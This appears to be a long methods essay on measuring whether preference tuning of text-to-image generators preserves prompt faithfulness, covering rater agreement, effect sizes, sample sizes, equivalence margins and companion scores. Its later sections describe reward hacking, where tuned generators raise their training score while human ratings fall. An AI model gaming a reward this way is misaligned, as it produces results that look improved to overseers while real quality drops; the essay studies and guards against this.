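The leaderboard comparison has a different weakness, because users voted on one set of images and Koo and colleagues computed the scores on another, generated from COCO captions. One pair of models is still useful to compare. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo is a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large trained further to make it faster. Their ratings from the votes were almost equal, at 1,073 and 1,069, but the Turbo version's CLIP score was 0.63 points lower, more than half of the range across all nine models. Either the extra training made the images less faithful to their prompts in ways voters didn't mind, or the lower score reflects something other than faithfulness.

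### How far people agree with each other

Human ratings also contain errors, and for years few researchers checked how large they were. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 37 papers on image generation, 20 of which included a human evaluation. Of those 20, four disclosed how many people rated each image, and none reported how well the raters agreed.

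The usual measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would. Otani and colleagues found that the wording of the rating scale alone could change it. Alpha was 0.07 when raters judged the match using vague labels such as "matches just slightly", and 0.26 when they used more specific ones such as "has several minor discrepancies".

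The choice of raters also mattered. With the better labels, loosely screened raters had an alpha of 0.10 for agreement on how well images matched the prompt, compared with 0.44 for workers with the platform's "Master" status. The loosely screened group rated real photographs only 0.31 points above Stable Diffusion's images for match, while the Masters rated them 0.63 points above. Careless raters therefore add noise and shrink the differences a metric is supposed to reproduce.

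Later studies report agreement more often, but the figures still vary. *GenAI-Bench* reports an alpha of 0.72 for its image ratings. Leiter and colleagues used attention checks on crowd workers, but alpha still ranged from −0.05 to 0.656 across 26 batches, with a median of 0.404. Three in-house annotators reached 0.604 on a smaller sample. The crowd workers were also less accurate than VQAScore at choosing the right image for a prompt, while the in-house annotators were more accurate than every metric. Using the crowd's answers as the reference would therefore have counted some of VQAScore's correct choices as errors.

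Studies often have few human judgments because they are expensive to collect. *Template-Based Text-to-Image Alignment for Language Accessibility* (Souayed, Ebling and Gao, 2025) found only a weak correlation between CLIPScore and the judgments of four accessibility experts. The study obtained 976 of the 2,600 expert annotations it had planned. The experts also judged whether images suited readers with intellectual disabilities, so the result is only loosely relevant to prompt faithfulness.

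In *CULTURALFRAMES*, three people from the relevant country scored how well each of 3,637 images matched its prompt, using 0, 0.5 or 1. Agreement between raters, measured by alpha, was 0.32, and the rank correlation between raters was 0.38. The best metric, UnifiedReward, had a correlation of 0.31 with the human ratings. Nayak and colleagues deliberately recruited a varied group of raters, which tends to lower agreement, and they point out that cultural expectations are partly subjective.

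Their raters also gave each image an overall score, which correlated more strongly with how well the image matched the prompt (0.68) than with its quality (0.45). But in side-by-side votes, quality often matters more. People may give more weight to the prompt match when they judge one image at a time, although a rater who likes an image may give it high marks for everything.

### Correcting for disagreement

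It is tempting to read 0.38 as the highest correlation a metric could reach in *CULTURALFRAMES*, which would make 0.31 an excellent result. That reading is wrong. When two people disagree, both contribute errors, but a perfect metric would contribute none. Psychologists estimate what the correlation would be without measurement error by using the correction for attenuation:

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of the score × reliability of the ratings)

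If one person's ratings have a reliability of 0.38, a perfect metric would correlate with them at √0.38, or 0.62. UnifiedReward's correlation of 0.31 is half of that, so its correlation is 0.50 after correcting for the unreliability of the ratings.

That assumes a comparison with one person's ratings. Averaging makes ratings more reliable, and for the average of k people the standard formula is

reliability of the average = k · r / (1 + (k − 1) · r)

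where r is the reliability of one person's ratings. For three people this gives 0.65, and the corrected correlation drops to 0.39. An evaluator who uses the single-rater figure for averaged ratings will therefore flatter the metric.

Correcting for disagreement among raters barely changes CLIPScore's correlation with human ratings on GenAI-Bench, so that disagreement can't be the main reason the correlation is low. If the alpha of 0.72 is a fair estimate of one person's reliability, the average of three people has a reliability of 0.89. The correction then raises CLIPScore's correlation from 0.168 to 0.18 and VQAScore's from 0.628 to 0.67. The formula is meant for Pearson correlations, but CLIPScore's Pearson correlation on this benchmark is nearly the same, at 0.164.

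When people and CLIP judge the same images, the score's reliability should be 1, because CLIPScore is always the same for the same image and prompt. A reliability that includes seed noise, such as the 0.75 assumed earlier, belongs in the formula only when people rated one set of images and the evaluator scored another, as in the leaderboard comparison.

When reliability is very low, the corrected correlation can exceed 1, which is impossible. For example, an observed correlation of 0.31 and a reliability of 0.08 give a corrected value of 1.10. The correction also multiplies the uncertainty by the same factor as the correlation, so a corrected figure based on a few noisy ratings can be high but too uncertain to be informative. The correction accounts only for random error. If raters and CLIP both give higher scores to pictures with a large central subject, that shared bias contributes to the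 observed correlation, and the correction enlarges its contribution.

### Why small changes are harder to follow

A base model and its tuned version differ less in faithfulness than the images in most benchmarks, which lowers the correlation even if the score is just as accurate. If r is the correlation in the mixed collection and u is the spread of true faithfulness in the narrow set divided by the spread in the mixed one, then

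r in the narrow set = r · u / √(1 − r² + r² · u²)

provided that the score follows faithfulness in a straight line with the same amount of error throughout. A correlation of 0.6 falls to 0.35 when the spread halves and to 0.18 when it shrinks to a quarter.

Human ratings of change are also noisier than ratings of single images. Suppose that the "before" and "after" ratings have the same spread, the same reliability R and a correlation of c with each other. The reliability of the difference between them is then

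reliability of the change = (R − c) / (1 − c)

With the GenAI-Bench figure of 0.89 for R and an assumed 0.7 for c, the reliability of the rating changes is about 0.62. A score whose true correlation with the changes is 0.6 would then have a measured correlation of 0.47. With the *CULTURALFRAMES* figure of 0.65 and a c of 0.5, the reliability falls to 0.30 and the measured correlation to 0.33. An evaluator who finds a weak correlation between changes should therefore check the ratings before concluding that the metric is at fault. Raters who compare the two images side by side may do better, because they judge the difference directly.

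Subtracting also removes the differences between prompts, which can raise the correlation, as it did for the score with the fixed bonuses. The two effects oppose each other, and their sizes depend on the models and the prompts. An evaluator therefore cannot use any published correlation over single images to determine how well CLIPScore tracks a particular model's changes.

None of the comparisons above correlates changes in a score with changes in human ratings after tuning, although some of the data would allow it. Kasaei and colleagues analysed images from six generators, including Stable Diffusion 2 and GORS, a version of Stable Diffusion 2 fine-tuned on images that match their prompts well. For each prompt with images from both generators, a researcher could subtract the Stable Diffusion 2 ratings and scores from those for GORS, then correlate the rating differences with the score differences.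 This would test the effect of tuning for faithfulness to the prompt rather than for preference, but it would require no new ratings.

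## Setting the smallest difference that matters and the sample it needs

With enough pictures, an evaluator can detect a change in CLIPScore that nobody would notice by eye. If MaPO's rise of 0.08 points is real, a test with about 22,700 pairs of pictures would probably find it statistically significant, but the evaluator still wouldn't know whether the pictures had become noticeably more faithful. In a small test, random variation can hide an improvement that people care about. The evaluator therefore has to decide how large a change must be to matter, then test enough prompts to detect a change of that size.

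### How medical researchers decide what matters

The smallest important difference is the smallest change in a score that corresponds to a difference people notice or care about. Revicki, Cella and colleagues (2006), in *Responsiveness and minimal important differences for patient reported outcomes*, describe how researchers estimate it for health questionnaires.

Anchor-based methods compare changes in the score with something outside it, often the patients' own reports. Patients fill in the questionnaire before and after treatment and also say how much better or worse they feel. In the simplest version,

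smallest important difference = mean change among patients who feel slightly better − mean change among patients who feel the same

If scores rise by 6 points among patients who report slight improvement and by 1 point among those who report no change, the smallest important difference is 5 points. This result can be misleading if the patients' reports have little or no correlation with the score.

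Distribution-based methods use only the spread or noise of the scores. Common choices are half a standard deviation and one standard error of measurement. Both are easy to calculate, but neither shows whether anyone cares about a change of that size. Revicki and colleagues consider half a standard deviation too large to be the smallest important difference, and put typical values at 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. They recommend using several anchors, giving them the most weight, and using distribution-based values as supporting evidence. They warn that one value is unlikely to suit every group of patients.

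### A questionnaire for patients' families

Shah, Finlay and colleagues (2024) used both kinds of method in *Responsiveness and minimal important change of the Family Reported Outcome Measure (FROM-16)*. FROM-16 is a 16-item questionnaire about how a patient's illness affects a family member. Total scores range from 0 to 32, and higher scores are worse. One hundred relatives filled in the questionnaire around the time the patient's treatment changed and again three months later, when they also said whether their own quality of life had improved, stayed the same or got worse.

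| Method | Improvement | Worsening | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor: cut-off that best separates relatives who reported the change from the rest | 6.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| Anchor: adjusted regression | 3.9 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| Distribution: one third of a standard deviation | | | 2.2 |
| Distribution: one standard error of measurement | | | 2.2 |
| Distribution: 1.96 standard errors of measurement | | | 4.2 |

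They averaged 4.0, 3.1 and 4.2 and rounded the result to 4 points.

That value is less certain than it looks. Only 24 of the 100 relatives reported any change, and the 95 per cent interval for the improvement cut-off runs from 1 to 8. The two distribution-based values of 2.2 are not independent evidence for each other. With the reliability of 0.89 that Shah and colleagues used, one standard error of measurement is √0.11, or 0.33, standard deviations, so the two methods are the same calculation. The average also includes 1.96 standard errors of measurement, which reflects noise in the questionnaire rather than what relatives care about.

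Even so, the study illustrates both problems. The smallest detectable change for one person is 1.96 × √2 × 2.16, or 6.0 points. A relative whose score improves by 4 points may have benefited noticeably, but the questionnaire can't distinguish that improvement from noise. Much smaller changes are detectable in a group. The 83 relatives in the responsiveness analysis improved by an average of 1.43 points, which was statistically significant but only about a third of the smallest important difference.

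Some relatives did benefit. The nine who said their lives had improved gained 6.9 points on average, and most of the others reported no change. An average gain from preference tuning can likewise come from a few corrected pictures among many that are no more faithful than before.

### What the spread of CLIPScores can't show

Distribution-based methods are appealing for CLIPScore because they need no human ratings. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025) gives untuned SD1.5 a CLIP score of 0.3532 ± 0.052. If 0.052 is the standard deviation across pictures, SD1.5 has a standard deviation of 5.2 points on a scale of 100 times the cosine. The error bars from Kang and colleagues imply a standard deviation of 6.5 points for SDXL. Half a standard deviation would then be 2.6 to 3.3 points, and 0.2 standard deviations would be 1.0 to 1.3.

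By the stricter rule, hardly any preference tuning would produce an important gain. Diffusion-DPO raised the score by 0.5 points on SD1.5 in *Ranking-based Preference Optimization* and by 1.17 on SDXL in tests by Kang and colleagues. Even DMPO's gain of 2.18 points on SDXL with PartiPrompts, reported by Li and colleagues, is less than half a standard deviation.

Much of the spread in scores across pictures can come from differences between prompts and have little to do with what people notice. Removing the most unusual prompts would shrink the standard deviation, and any smallest important difference based on it, although people would judge the remaining pictures exactly as before. The spread is useful for planning a test, but only human judgments can show which differences matter.

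### Linking score differences to people's choices

In machine translation, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) linked score differences to human judgments in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, using human ratings and automatic scores for 6,530 pairs of translation systems. For each size of score difference, they took the 300 pairs closest to it and counted how often the system with the better score was also the one human raters preferred. They then fitted a smooth curve to the results. BLEU, the older of the two metrics below, counts word sequences that a translation shares with a reference translation. CometKiwi is a neural network that needs no reference.

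| Agreement with people | Difference in BLEU | Difference in CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 1.06 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 2.34 | 0.53 |
| 90% | Never reached | 0.85 |

A developer who sees a gain of 1 BLEU point can look up how often people would agree with the ranking, which is a little under 65 per cent of the time. The p-value from a significance test doesn't show this. When Kocmi and colleagues scored the same systems on increasing numbers of sentences, the p-value kept falling while the score difference stayed about the same.

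The thresholds depend on whether the systems being compared are related. A gain of 2 BLEU points agreed with human judgment about 90 per cent of the time when one system was an improved version of the other, but only about 55 per cent of the time for unrelated systems. Thresholds for preference tuning should therefore come from pairs of base and tuned models rather than a leaderboard of unrelated generators. Kocmi and colleagues also lacked the data to test whether a one-point gain means the same at 20 BLEU as at 60, a question that saturation raises for image-text similarity scores too.

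Agreement in their study means only that the system people prefer also scores higher on the metric. People may prefer it by a tiny margin, so 80 per cent agreement doesn't mean 80 per cent of readers would notice the difference. A version of the study for images should record the human win rate for each pair of models as well as which model won.

No one appears to have published an equivalent table for CLIPScore or other image scores. To make one, researchers would generate pictures from the same prompts with many base models and several tuned versions of each. For every pair of models, they would record the difference in mean score and the share of people who think one model's pictures match the prompts better. They could then find the smallest score difference at which people reliably prefer the higher-scoring model, for example with an expected win rate of 60 per cent. With 100 votes and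 no ties, a win rate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so each pair needs at least 100 votes to distinguish 60 per cent from an even split.

The wording of the question also affects the win rate. In the human study for *FOCUS* (2025), a method for prompts with several subjects, 50 participants made 2,000 choices between pictures generated from the same prompt. They chose the picture that rendered all the subjects correctly or, if both did equally well, the one they preferred visually. This is a reasonable way to avoid ties, but it means the win rate partly reflects appearance.

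There may be no useful threshold for CLIPScore. *One Rewrite to Fix Them All?* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents TARA, which finds errors in a picture, rewrites the prompt to address them and generates the picture again. With SD1.5, raters preferred TARA's picture for consistency with the prompt in 62 per cent of cases and the original in 18 per cent, but the mean CLIP score rose only from 31.66 to 31.71. With the newer generator Flux-dev, raters preferred TARA's picture by 58 to 20 per cent, and the mean score rose from 31.53 to 31.71.

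These figures probably exaggerate CLIP's insensitivity. TARA kept the original picture for many prompts, which dilutes the change in the mean score, while the raters may have seen mostly changed pictures. TARA also rewrites prompts instead of tuning the generator. But if tuned models show the same pattern, people will often see a clear improvement where the CLIPScore difference is close to zero. The table will then have no useful cut-off, just as BLEU has none for 90 per cent agreement.

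### How many prompts a test needs

Once the evaluator has chosen a difference to look for, the required sample depends on the standardised paired difference d, the mean change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change at the 5 per cent significance level,

n ≈ 7.85 / d²

where n is the number of independent before-and-after pairs. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². A result is significant if the mean change is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true change were exactly that large, chance would put half of all results below the line. Adding 0.84 standard errors raises the chance of a significant result from 50 to 80 per cent.

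The published win rates for SDXL on Pick-a-Pic prompts give these sample sizes:

| Change to detect | d | Independent pairs |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore, Diffusion-DPO | 0.60 | 22 |
| CLIP, Diffusion-DPO | 0.27 | 106 |
| CLIP, MaPO | 0.02 | 22,700 |

(The calculation uses unrounded values of d, 0.272 for CLIP with Diffusion-DPO. The last row assumes that the standard deviation of the changes is 4.3 points, as for Diffusion-DPO.)

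CLIPScore therefore needs almost five times as many prompts as PickScore to detect the effect of the same tuning. For very small samples, the exact calculation gives a sample size about two pairs larger.

Planning a test around a published gain is risky. Researchers measured two gains for Diffusion-DPO on HPDv2 prompts, and a test planned around the smaller one needs nearly eight times as many pairs as a test planned around the larger. An evaluator who knows the smallest difference that matters should use that instead. If it is 0.5 points and the changes have a standard deviation of 4.3, the effect size d is 0.12 and the test needs about 580 pairs.

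### Why more seeds don't replace more prompts

The 2,500 pairs of pictures in Kang and colleagues' SDXL tests are not independent, because they came from 500 prompts with five seeds each. If tuning helps the model draw the two cats in one prompt, it will probably help with several seeds, so a second seed adds less information than a second prompt would. Treating repeated samples as independent makes the standard error too small, according to *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing language models.

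With n prompts and k seeds per prompt, the equivalent number of independent pairs is

n · k / (1 + (k − 1) · ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the changes that two seeds give for the same prompt. If ρ is 0, five seeds are worth five prompts, and if ρ is 1, they are worth one. In the invented four-prompt example used to split the variance, the changes had a variance of 0.48 between prompts and 0.38 between seeds, so ρ was 0.48/0.86, or 0.56. At that value, 2,500 pictures from 500 prompts are worth about 770 independent pairs. The 106 pairs for Diffusion-DPO's CLIP gain could be 106 prompts with one seed each or 69 prompts with five, but the second test needs more than three times as many pictures.

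*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for standard errors with paired and clustered data. An evaluator can also use a prompt-level bootstrap, which needs no estimate of ρ:

1. Subtract the untuned model's score from the tuned model's score for every prompt and seed.
2. Draw as many prompts as the test contains, at random and with replacement, and include all the seeds of each prompt drawn.
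3. Calculate the mean change in this new sample.
4. Repeat the draw 10,000 times and sort the means. The middle 95 per cent of them form the 95 per cent interval.

In the four-prompt example, the average changes were 0.5, 1.5, −0.5 and 0.5. One bootstrap draw might contain the second prompt twice, the third once and the fourth once, for a mean of 0.75. Because every draw keeps a prompt's seeds together, extra seeds can't make the interval artificially narrow. Four prompts are far too few for a real bootstrap.

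Liu and colleagues used a bootstrap of this kind on 4,800 paired evaluations and found that TARA raised the share of prompt requirements met by 4.11 points over an earlier prompt rewriter, with a 95 per cent interval from 3.45 to 4.80. If some prompts are near copies, such as "two red cubes" and "two blue cubes", the evaluator should draw them as a group. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with paraphrases of a question.

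### Testing the claim that faithfulness was preserved

With ten prompts, almost no drop in CLIPScore would be statistically significant. If developers who tune for appearance can cite the lack of a significant drop as evidence that faithfulness was preserved, they have an incentive to run small tests.

In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 claims that compressing a language model had left its performance essentially unchanged. None of them stated in advance an equivalence margin, the largest loss that would count as negligible. A claim of "no loss" can't be tested without one.

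The usual equivalence test uses a 90 per cent interval for the mean change. The two models count as equivalent if the whole interval lies between −m and +m, where m is the margin. A claim of no loss allows for gains, so only the lower end has to be above −m. An evaluator can use the middle 90 per cent of the prompt-level bootstrap means as the interval.

A difference can be both detectable and negligible by this standard. *NOLLI* (2026) compared language models' accuracy on Korean and English versions of puzzles. Four models showed statistically significant differences of up to 4.8 points, but all were within the 10-point margin.

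The margin has to be fixed before scoring because a slightly wider one can change the conclusion. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of language-model designs. At a margin of 0.02 in the training loss, five pairs counted as equivalent, and at 0.03 all ten did.

Developers also have to justify the margin. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because this was about 0.2 standard deviations. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) used 0.25 points on a five-point rating scale, which is stricter than half a standard deviation. Such rules are too lenient for CLIPScore. If a wrong colour lowers a picture's score by 1.2 points, as in the earlier illustration, a margin of 0.2 standard deviations, or 1.3 points, would allow a new colour error in every picture.

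A better margin starts from the errors themselves. Suppose that the evaluator will accept a net loss of fewer than five pictures per hundred. The margin is then 0.05 times the average fall in the score per error. For an 80 per cent chance of confirming that there was no loss, when there really was none, the test needs

n ≈ 6.18 × (s / m)²

independent pairs, where s is the standard deviation of the changes and 6.18 is (1.645 + 0.84)². (Singh uses the same multiplier for two-sided equivalence, but there it gives only a 60 per cent chance of success, because the interval has to clear both ends of the margin. The correct multiplier is 8.56.) With s at 4.3 points and illustrative values for the errors:

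| Error | Average fall per error | Margin | Independent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing object | 5 points | 0.25 | 1,800 |
| Wrong colour | 1.2 points | 0.06 | 32,000 |
| Wrong position | 0.05 points | 0.0025 | 18 million |

With a large test, CLIPScore can therefore support a claim that tuning did not remove objects, but a claim about their positions realistically needs another measure.

### One claim that passes and one that fails

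The MaPO results from Kang and colleagues illustrate the test with the margin of 0.25 for missing objects. SDXL's CLIP score on PartiPrompts fell by 0.04, from 35.72 to 35.68, across about 1,600 prompts with one seed each. If the changes again have a standard deviation of 4.3 points, the standard error is 4.3/√1600, or 0.11, and the 90 per cent interval for the change runs from −0.22 to 0.14. The claim passes because the lower end is above −0.25.

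On HPDv2 prompts, CLIPScore went from 38.86 to 38.58, a change of −0.28. With 400 prompts, the standard error is 0.22 and the 90 per cent interval runs from −0.63 to 0.07. The claim fails because the true loss could be well over 0.25, which is large enough to matter. This doesn't prove that MaPO made the pictures less faithful. A developer could still truthfully report that CLIPScore did not fall significantly, because the 95 per cent interval, from −0.70 to 0.14, includes zero.

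A real test would have fixed the margin before anyone saw the scores and included evidence that the score falls when objects disappear from the images. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* ran this kind of check by including a different design whose loss was clearly outside the band of the others, which showed that the measure could detect a difference. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) similarly used the same margin and sample size to accept one model as equivalent to a stronger one and reject another.

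To check whether CLIPScore detects missing objects, the evaluator can take the untuned model's pictures, replace 5% of them with pictures that lack a requested object, and score them all against the original prompts. The mean should fall by about 0.25. If it hardly changes, the pass on PartiPrompts is not evidence about objects. Testing CLIPScore on the collapsed version of SD1.5 is not enough, because the score can fall for ruined pictures and still hardly change when a few objects are missing.

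Even a valid passing result applies only to the average score. Singh compared two compressed versions of a language model whose accuracy differed by 0.58 points. On 17.7 per cent of the questions, one version was right and the other wrong, and each was right on about half of those questions. A tuned image generator could likewise restore missing objects on some prompts and lose objects on as many others. Developers who claim that tuning preserved faithfulness should therefore also report how many prompts improved and how many got worse.

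## Choosing companion measures and keeping them out of training

CLIPScore can help show that tuning did not remove objects, but it would need about 18 million pairs of pictures to show that tuning did not misplace them. An evaluator who cares about positions, counts or negation therefore needs a companion measure. The main candidates are question-based scores and learned preference scores. Both have faults, and both become much weaker evidence once developers have used them to train the generator.

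### One question or many

VQAScore comes from Lin, Pathak and colleagues, in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*. It puts the whole prompt into one question:

VQAScore = P("yes" | picture, "Does this figure show [prompt]? Please answer yes or no.")

The score can rise or fall slightly even when the model's most likely answer stays the same. Unlike CLIP, the model processes the words together with many small parts of the picture, so a word like "under" can affect how it relates the cubes to the table. (The original VQAScore model still takes its picture features from CLIP's image network, so it isn't completely separate from CLIPScore.)

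TIFA can show which detail of a prompt an image gets wrong, which a single probability can't, because it asks about each detail separately and counts the answers that match the expected ones. *TIFA* (2023) supplies about 4,000 prompts with 25,000 ready-made questions, or roughly six per prompt. DSG has stricter rules for writing questions. According to *DreamSync* (2023), DSG's questions are atomic, distinct, unambiguous and valid, so each one checks a single detail and none repeats another. Soft-TIFA scores each question by the probability of the expected answer instead of marking it right or wrong, so a cube that the model identifies as red with low confidence scores lower than an obviously red one.

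Splitting a prompt into questions can lose the connections between its parts. For Lin and colleagues' example "someone talks on the phone happily while another person sits angrily", DSG generates the question of whether "the someone" is happy. A picture with the moods reversed would also pass. Ramos and colleagues applied DSG's procedure to Winoground's reordered captions and got identical sets of questions for 13 per cent of the pairs. With the same vision-language model, VQAScore matched both captions to both pictures in 75.5 per cent of Winoground examples and DSG in 44.5 per cent, compared with 16.7 per cent for guessing. VQAScore is the better choice when word order matters, though a list of questions is more useful for finding out what went wrong.

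### When the right answer is no

DSG counts only "yes" as a correct answer. If a prompt asks for a kitchen with no people and the question is "Are there people?", a correct picture gets no credit and a picture with people passes. Tuning that removed the people would lower the score. The rule also inflates scores when the model answering the questions is biased toward "yes", and a model that always answered "yes" would give every picture full marks.

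Ramos and colleagues measured the damage with 5,914 photographs, each with one correct caption and three wrong ones. A score passes if it gives the correct caption the highest value, which random guessing would do 25 per cent of the time. All the scores used the vision-language model Qwen3.5-27B.

| Score | All photographs | Correct caption is a negation |
|---|---|---|
| Soft-TIFA, always expecting "yes" | 19.1% | 2.6% |
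| DSG | 34.7% | 10.7% |
| VQAScore | 84.7% | 84.4% |
| DEPICT's agreement rule | 88.3% | 87.0% |
| DEPICT, merged with VQAScore | 86.9% | 86.2% |

DEPICT's remedy is to ask each question twice, once about the picture and once about the prompt with the picture removed. Let y₁ and n₁ be the probabilities of "yes" and "no" from the picture, and y₂ and n₂ those from the prompt. The agreement on one question is

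agreement = y₁ · y₂ + n₁ · n₂

Suppose the prompt is "two red cubes on a blue table, and no ball", and the question is whether there is a ball. Given the prompt, the model assigns a probability of 0.05 to "yes" and 0.95 to "no".

| Picture | "Yes" from the picture | "No" from the picture | Score if "yes" is expected | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ball, as requested | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
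| A ball beside the cubes | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.14 |

DEPICT then averages the agreements, weighting each question by the gap between y₂ and n₂. The question about the ball gets a weight of 0.9. A question about whether the table is wooden would get a weight close to 0, because the prompt leaves the answer completely open. The final score is the mean of this weighted average and VQAScore.

The contrast between 19 and 88 per cent is real, but part of it comes from how Ramos and colleagues wrote the questions. They told the question-writing model to phrase every question positively, then scored Soft-TIFA as if every answer should be "yes". In *LogicVal*, Sam Abraham, Alirezaie and Rahnama (2026) store an expected answer for each Soft-TIFA question, as the original TIFA did. Storing "no" where it is the right answer avoids most of the problem without DEPICT, and the problem hardly arises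 with VQAScore.

DEPICT also has a weakness that isn't visible in its formula. Both answers come from one model, so if that model makes the same wrong assumption about the prompt and the picture, the two errors count as agreement. Ramos and colleagues suggest using a different model for each answer, which requires running two models.

### Replacing the model that answers

*TIFA* describes its score as robust to the choice of question-answering model. Ramos and colleagues' tests with eleven newer models suggest that this robustness depends on the prompts. On the 160 prompts that TIFA's developers used for human ratings, DSG's correlation with human ratings was between 0.59 and 0.68 for ten of the models. With the eleventh, a version of Gemma 4 without a separate vision encoder, it was 0.29. On Winoground, DSG scored from 13 to 46 per cent with the same ten models.

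A newer model may also be worse. Replacing Qwen3.6-27B with Qwen3.8-27B lowered VQAScore's Winoground result from 76.7 to 63.2 per cent. It also lowered DSG's Winoground result from 45.8 to 38.3 per cent but raised its negation result from 26.2 to 51.7 per cent, so the replacement changed which errors DSG detected as well as its overall accuracy.

An evaluator should record the exact scoring model and question wording, and use them for pictures generated both before and after tuning. Models with downloadable weights are safer for this than hosted ones, which a provider can update or withdraw.

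### Scores trained on people's choices

PickScore and HPSv2 are fine-tuned versions of CLIP. They still compute the similarity of two embeddings, as Shen, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*. Each picture gets a single vector, so these scores can share CLIP's difficulty with word order and positions.

Lin and colleagues' results on Winoground fit this account. CLIPScore matched both captions and both pictures in 7.8 per cent of examples and PickScore in 6.8, well below the 16.7 expected from guessing. They did especially badly when the caption stayed fixed and the picture changed, at 11.5 and 12.5 per cent, compared with 25 from guessing. This is most likely because one of the two pictures usually scored higher with both captions. Fine-tuning CLIP can help it detect simpler errors, and PickScore beat CLIPScore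 on Leiter and colleagues' pairs with one altered property. But if preference tuning corrects object positions and neither score rises, PickScore adds little evidence beyond CLIPScore. ImageReward and HPSv3 are less closely related to CLIP, since their developers started from other vision-language models.

Learned preference scores can detect a gain that people like without showing why they like it. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) gives an example from a generator tuned on HPSv3. The prompt describes only a conical chef's hat hidden behind a round snowball. The tuned generator adds a person, and the picture still gets a high HPSv3 score.

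The scores also reward particular looks. Shen and colleagues list reddish tones for HPSv2, purple tones for PickScore and overexposed areas for ImageReward. In *Follow-Your-Preference++*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) tuned two models that fill in missing parts of pictures and had GPT-4 rate how vivid the results were. BrushNet's colour rating was 81.3 after tuning with HPSv2 and 70.6 after tuning with PickScore, but FLUX.1 Fill's two ratings differed by only 1.2 points.

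Yuan and colleagues trace this to the training data. In HPSv2's data, GPT-4 rated the chosen pictures 4.1 points higher for colour than the rejected ones. In Pick-a-Pic, the data for PickScore, the difference was −0.2. This explains why HPSv2 rewards vivid colours, but a difference so close to zero hardly explains why PickScore would reward muted ones.

Automated scores also often fail to penalize visibly broken objects. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, collected 202 pairs of pictures in which only one picture had visible flaws, such as duplicated limbs. The Human Preference Score rated the sound picture higher in 108 pairs, no better than chance. An aesthetic score did so in only 84 pairs, and ImageReward in 133. A faithfulness score based on an object detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs, because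 a detector still labels a tennis racket with a bent frame as a tennis racket.

The times below are Ramos and colleagues' measurements with Qwen3.5-27B on one Nvidia B300 processor, and they include writing the questions.

| Score | Gain it can detect | Main weakness | Cost per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAScore | Faithfulness, including word order and negation | Doesn't show which detail is wrong | 0.10 seconds |
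| Soft-TIFA | Faithfulness, detail by detail | Can lose how details relate | 0.36 seconds |
| DSG | Faithfulness, detail by detail | Also fails when the right answer is "no" | 0.38 seconds |
| DEPICT | Faithfulness, including negation | One model gives both answers | 0.49 seconds |
| PickScore, HPSv2 | Preference, for whatever reason | Mix looks with faithfulness | One pass through a CLIP-sized network |

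Scoring 5,000 pictures would take about 8 minutes with VQAScore and about 41 with DEPICT, or less with DEPICT if several pictures share a prompt and its questions. So with suitable hardware, computing time is a poor reason to report CLIPScore alone.

### Why training uses up a score

Any automatic score is partly quality and partly error:

score = quality + error

Suppose that the two are unrelated and normally distributed, and that someone keeps only pictures whose scores are above average by an amount Δ. On average, the quality of those pictures is higher by

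Δ × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If a score's errors vary as much as true quality does, pictures chosen for scoring 2 points above average are only 1 point better. The other point is error, which the same score can't detect. A second score would show the true gain if its errors were unrelated to the first score's, but would overstate the gain if it shared them.

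Training a generator on a score can do more harm than using the score to choose pictures, because the generator can learn to make pictures unlike any that the score's developers used. The score's error may then keep growing while picture quality falls. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets high scores by exploiting the score's flaws. A rise in the score used for training shows that the optimisation worked, but not that the pictures are better.

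Choosing a checkpoint by a score also makes that score a less reliable measure of improvement, though less so than training on it does. Ban and colleagues saved five checkpoints from each training run and reported the one that did best with a Gemini model as judge. Their final FLUX.2 model beat the untuned one in 66.0 per cent of comparisons according to Gemini, but in only 57.2 per cent according to GPT-5.4, which was not used to choose the checkpoint. The judges may just have different standards, but the GPT-5.4 figure is safer to report.

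### Scores that rose while human ratings fell

Shen and colleagues provide the clearest documented case. They tuned the generator FLUX.1-dev with several methods, all using HPSv2.1 as the reward. Ten trained annotators and three experts then rated pictures for 500 prompts on a four-level scale. The last two columns give the share of pictures rated "excellent".

| Model | HPSv2.1 (the reward) | PickScore | GenEval | Excellent realism | Excellent overall |
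|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.289 | 22.67 | 67.8 | 8.2% | 5.3% |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 22.98 | 65.6 | 5.5% | 3.1% |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 22.93 | 63.6 | 8.3% | 4.7% |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 22.80 | 58.5 | 5.3% | 3.7% |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 23.04 | 66.5 | 38.9% | 29.4% |

With ReFL and DanceGRPO, the reward rose but both human ratings fell. PickScore also rose, although neither method trained on it, so an evaluator who used it as the held-out check would have reported an improvement. GenEval fell with every method, most with DanceGRPO.

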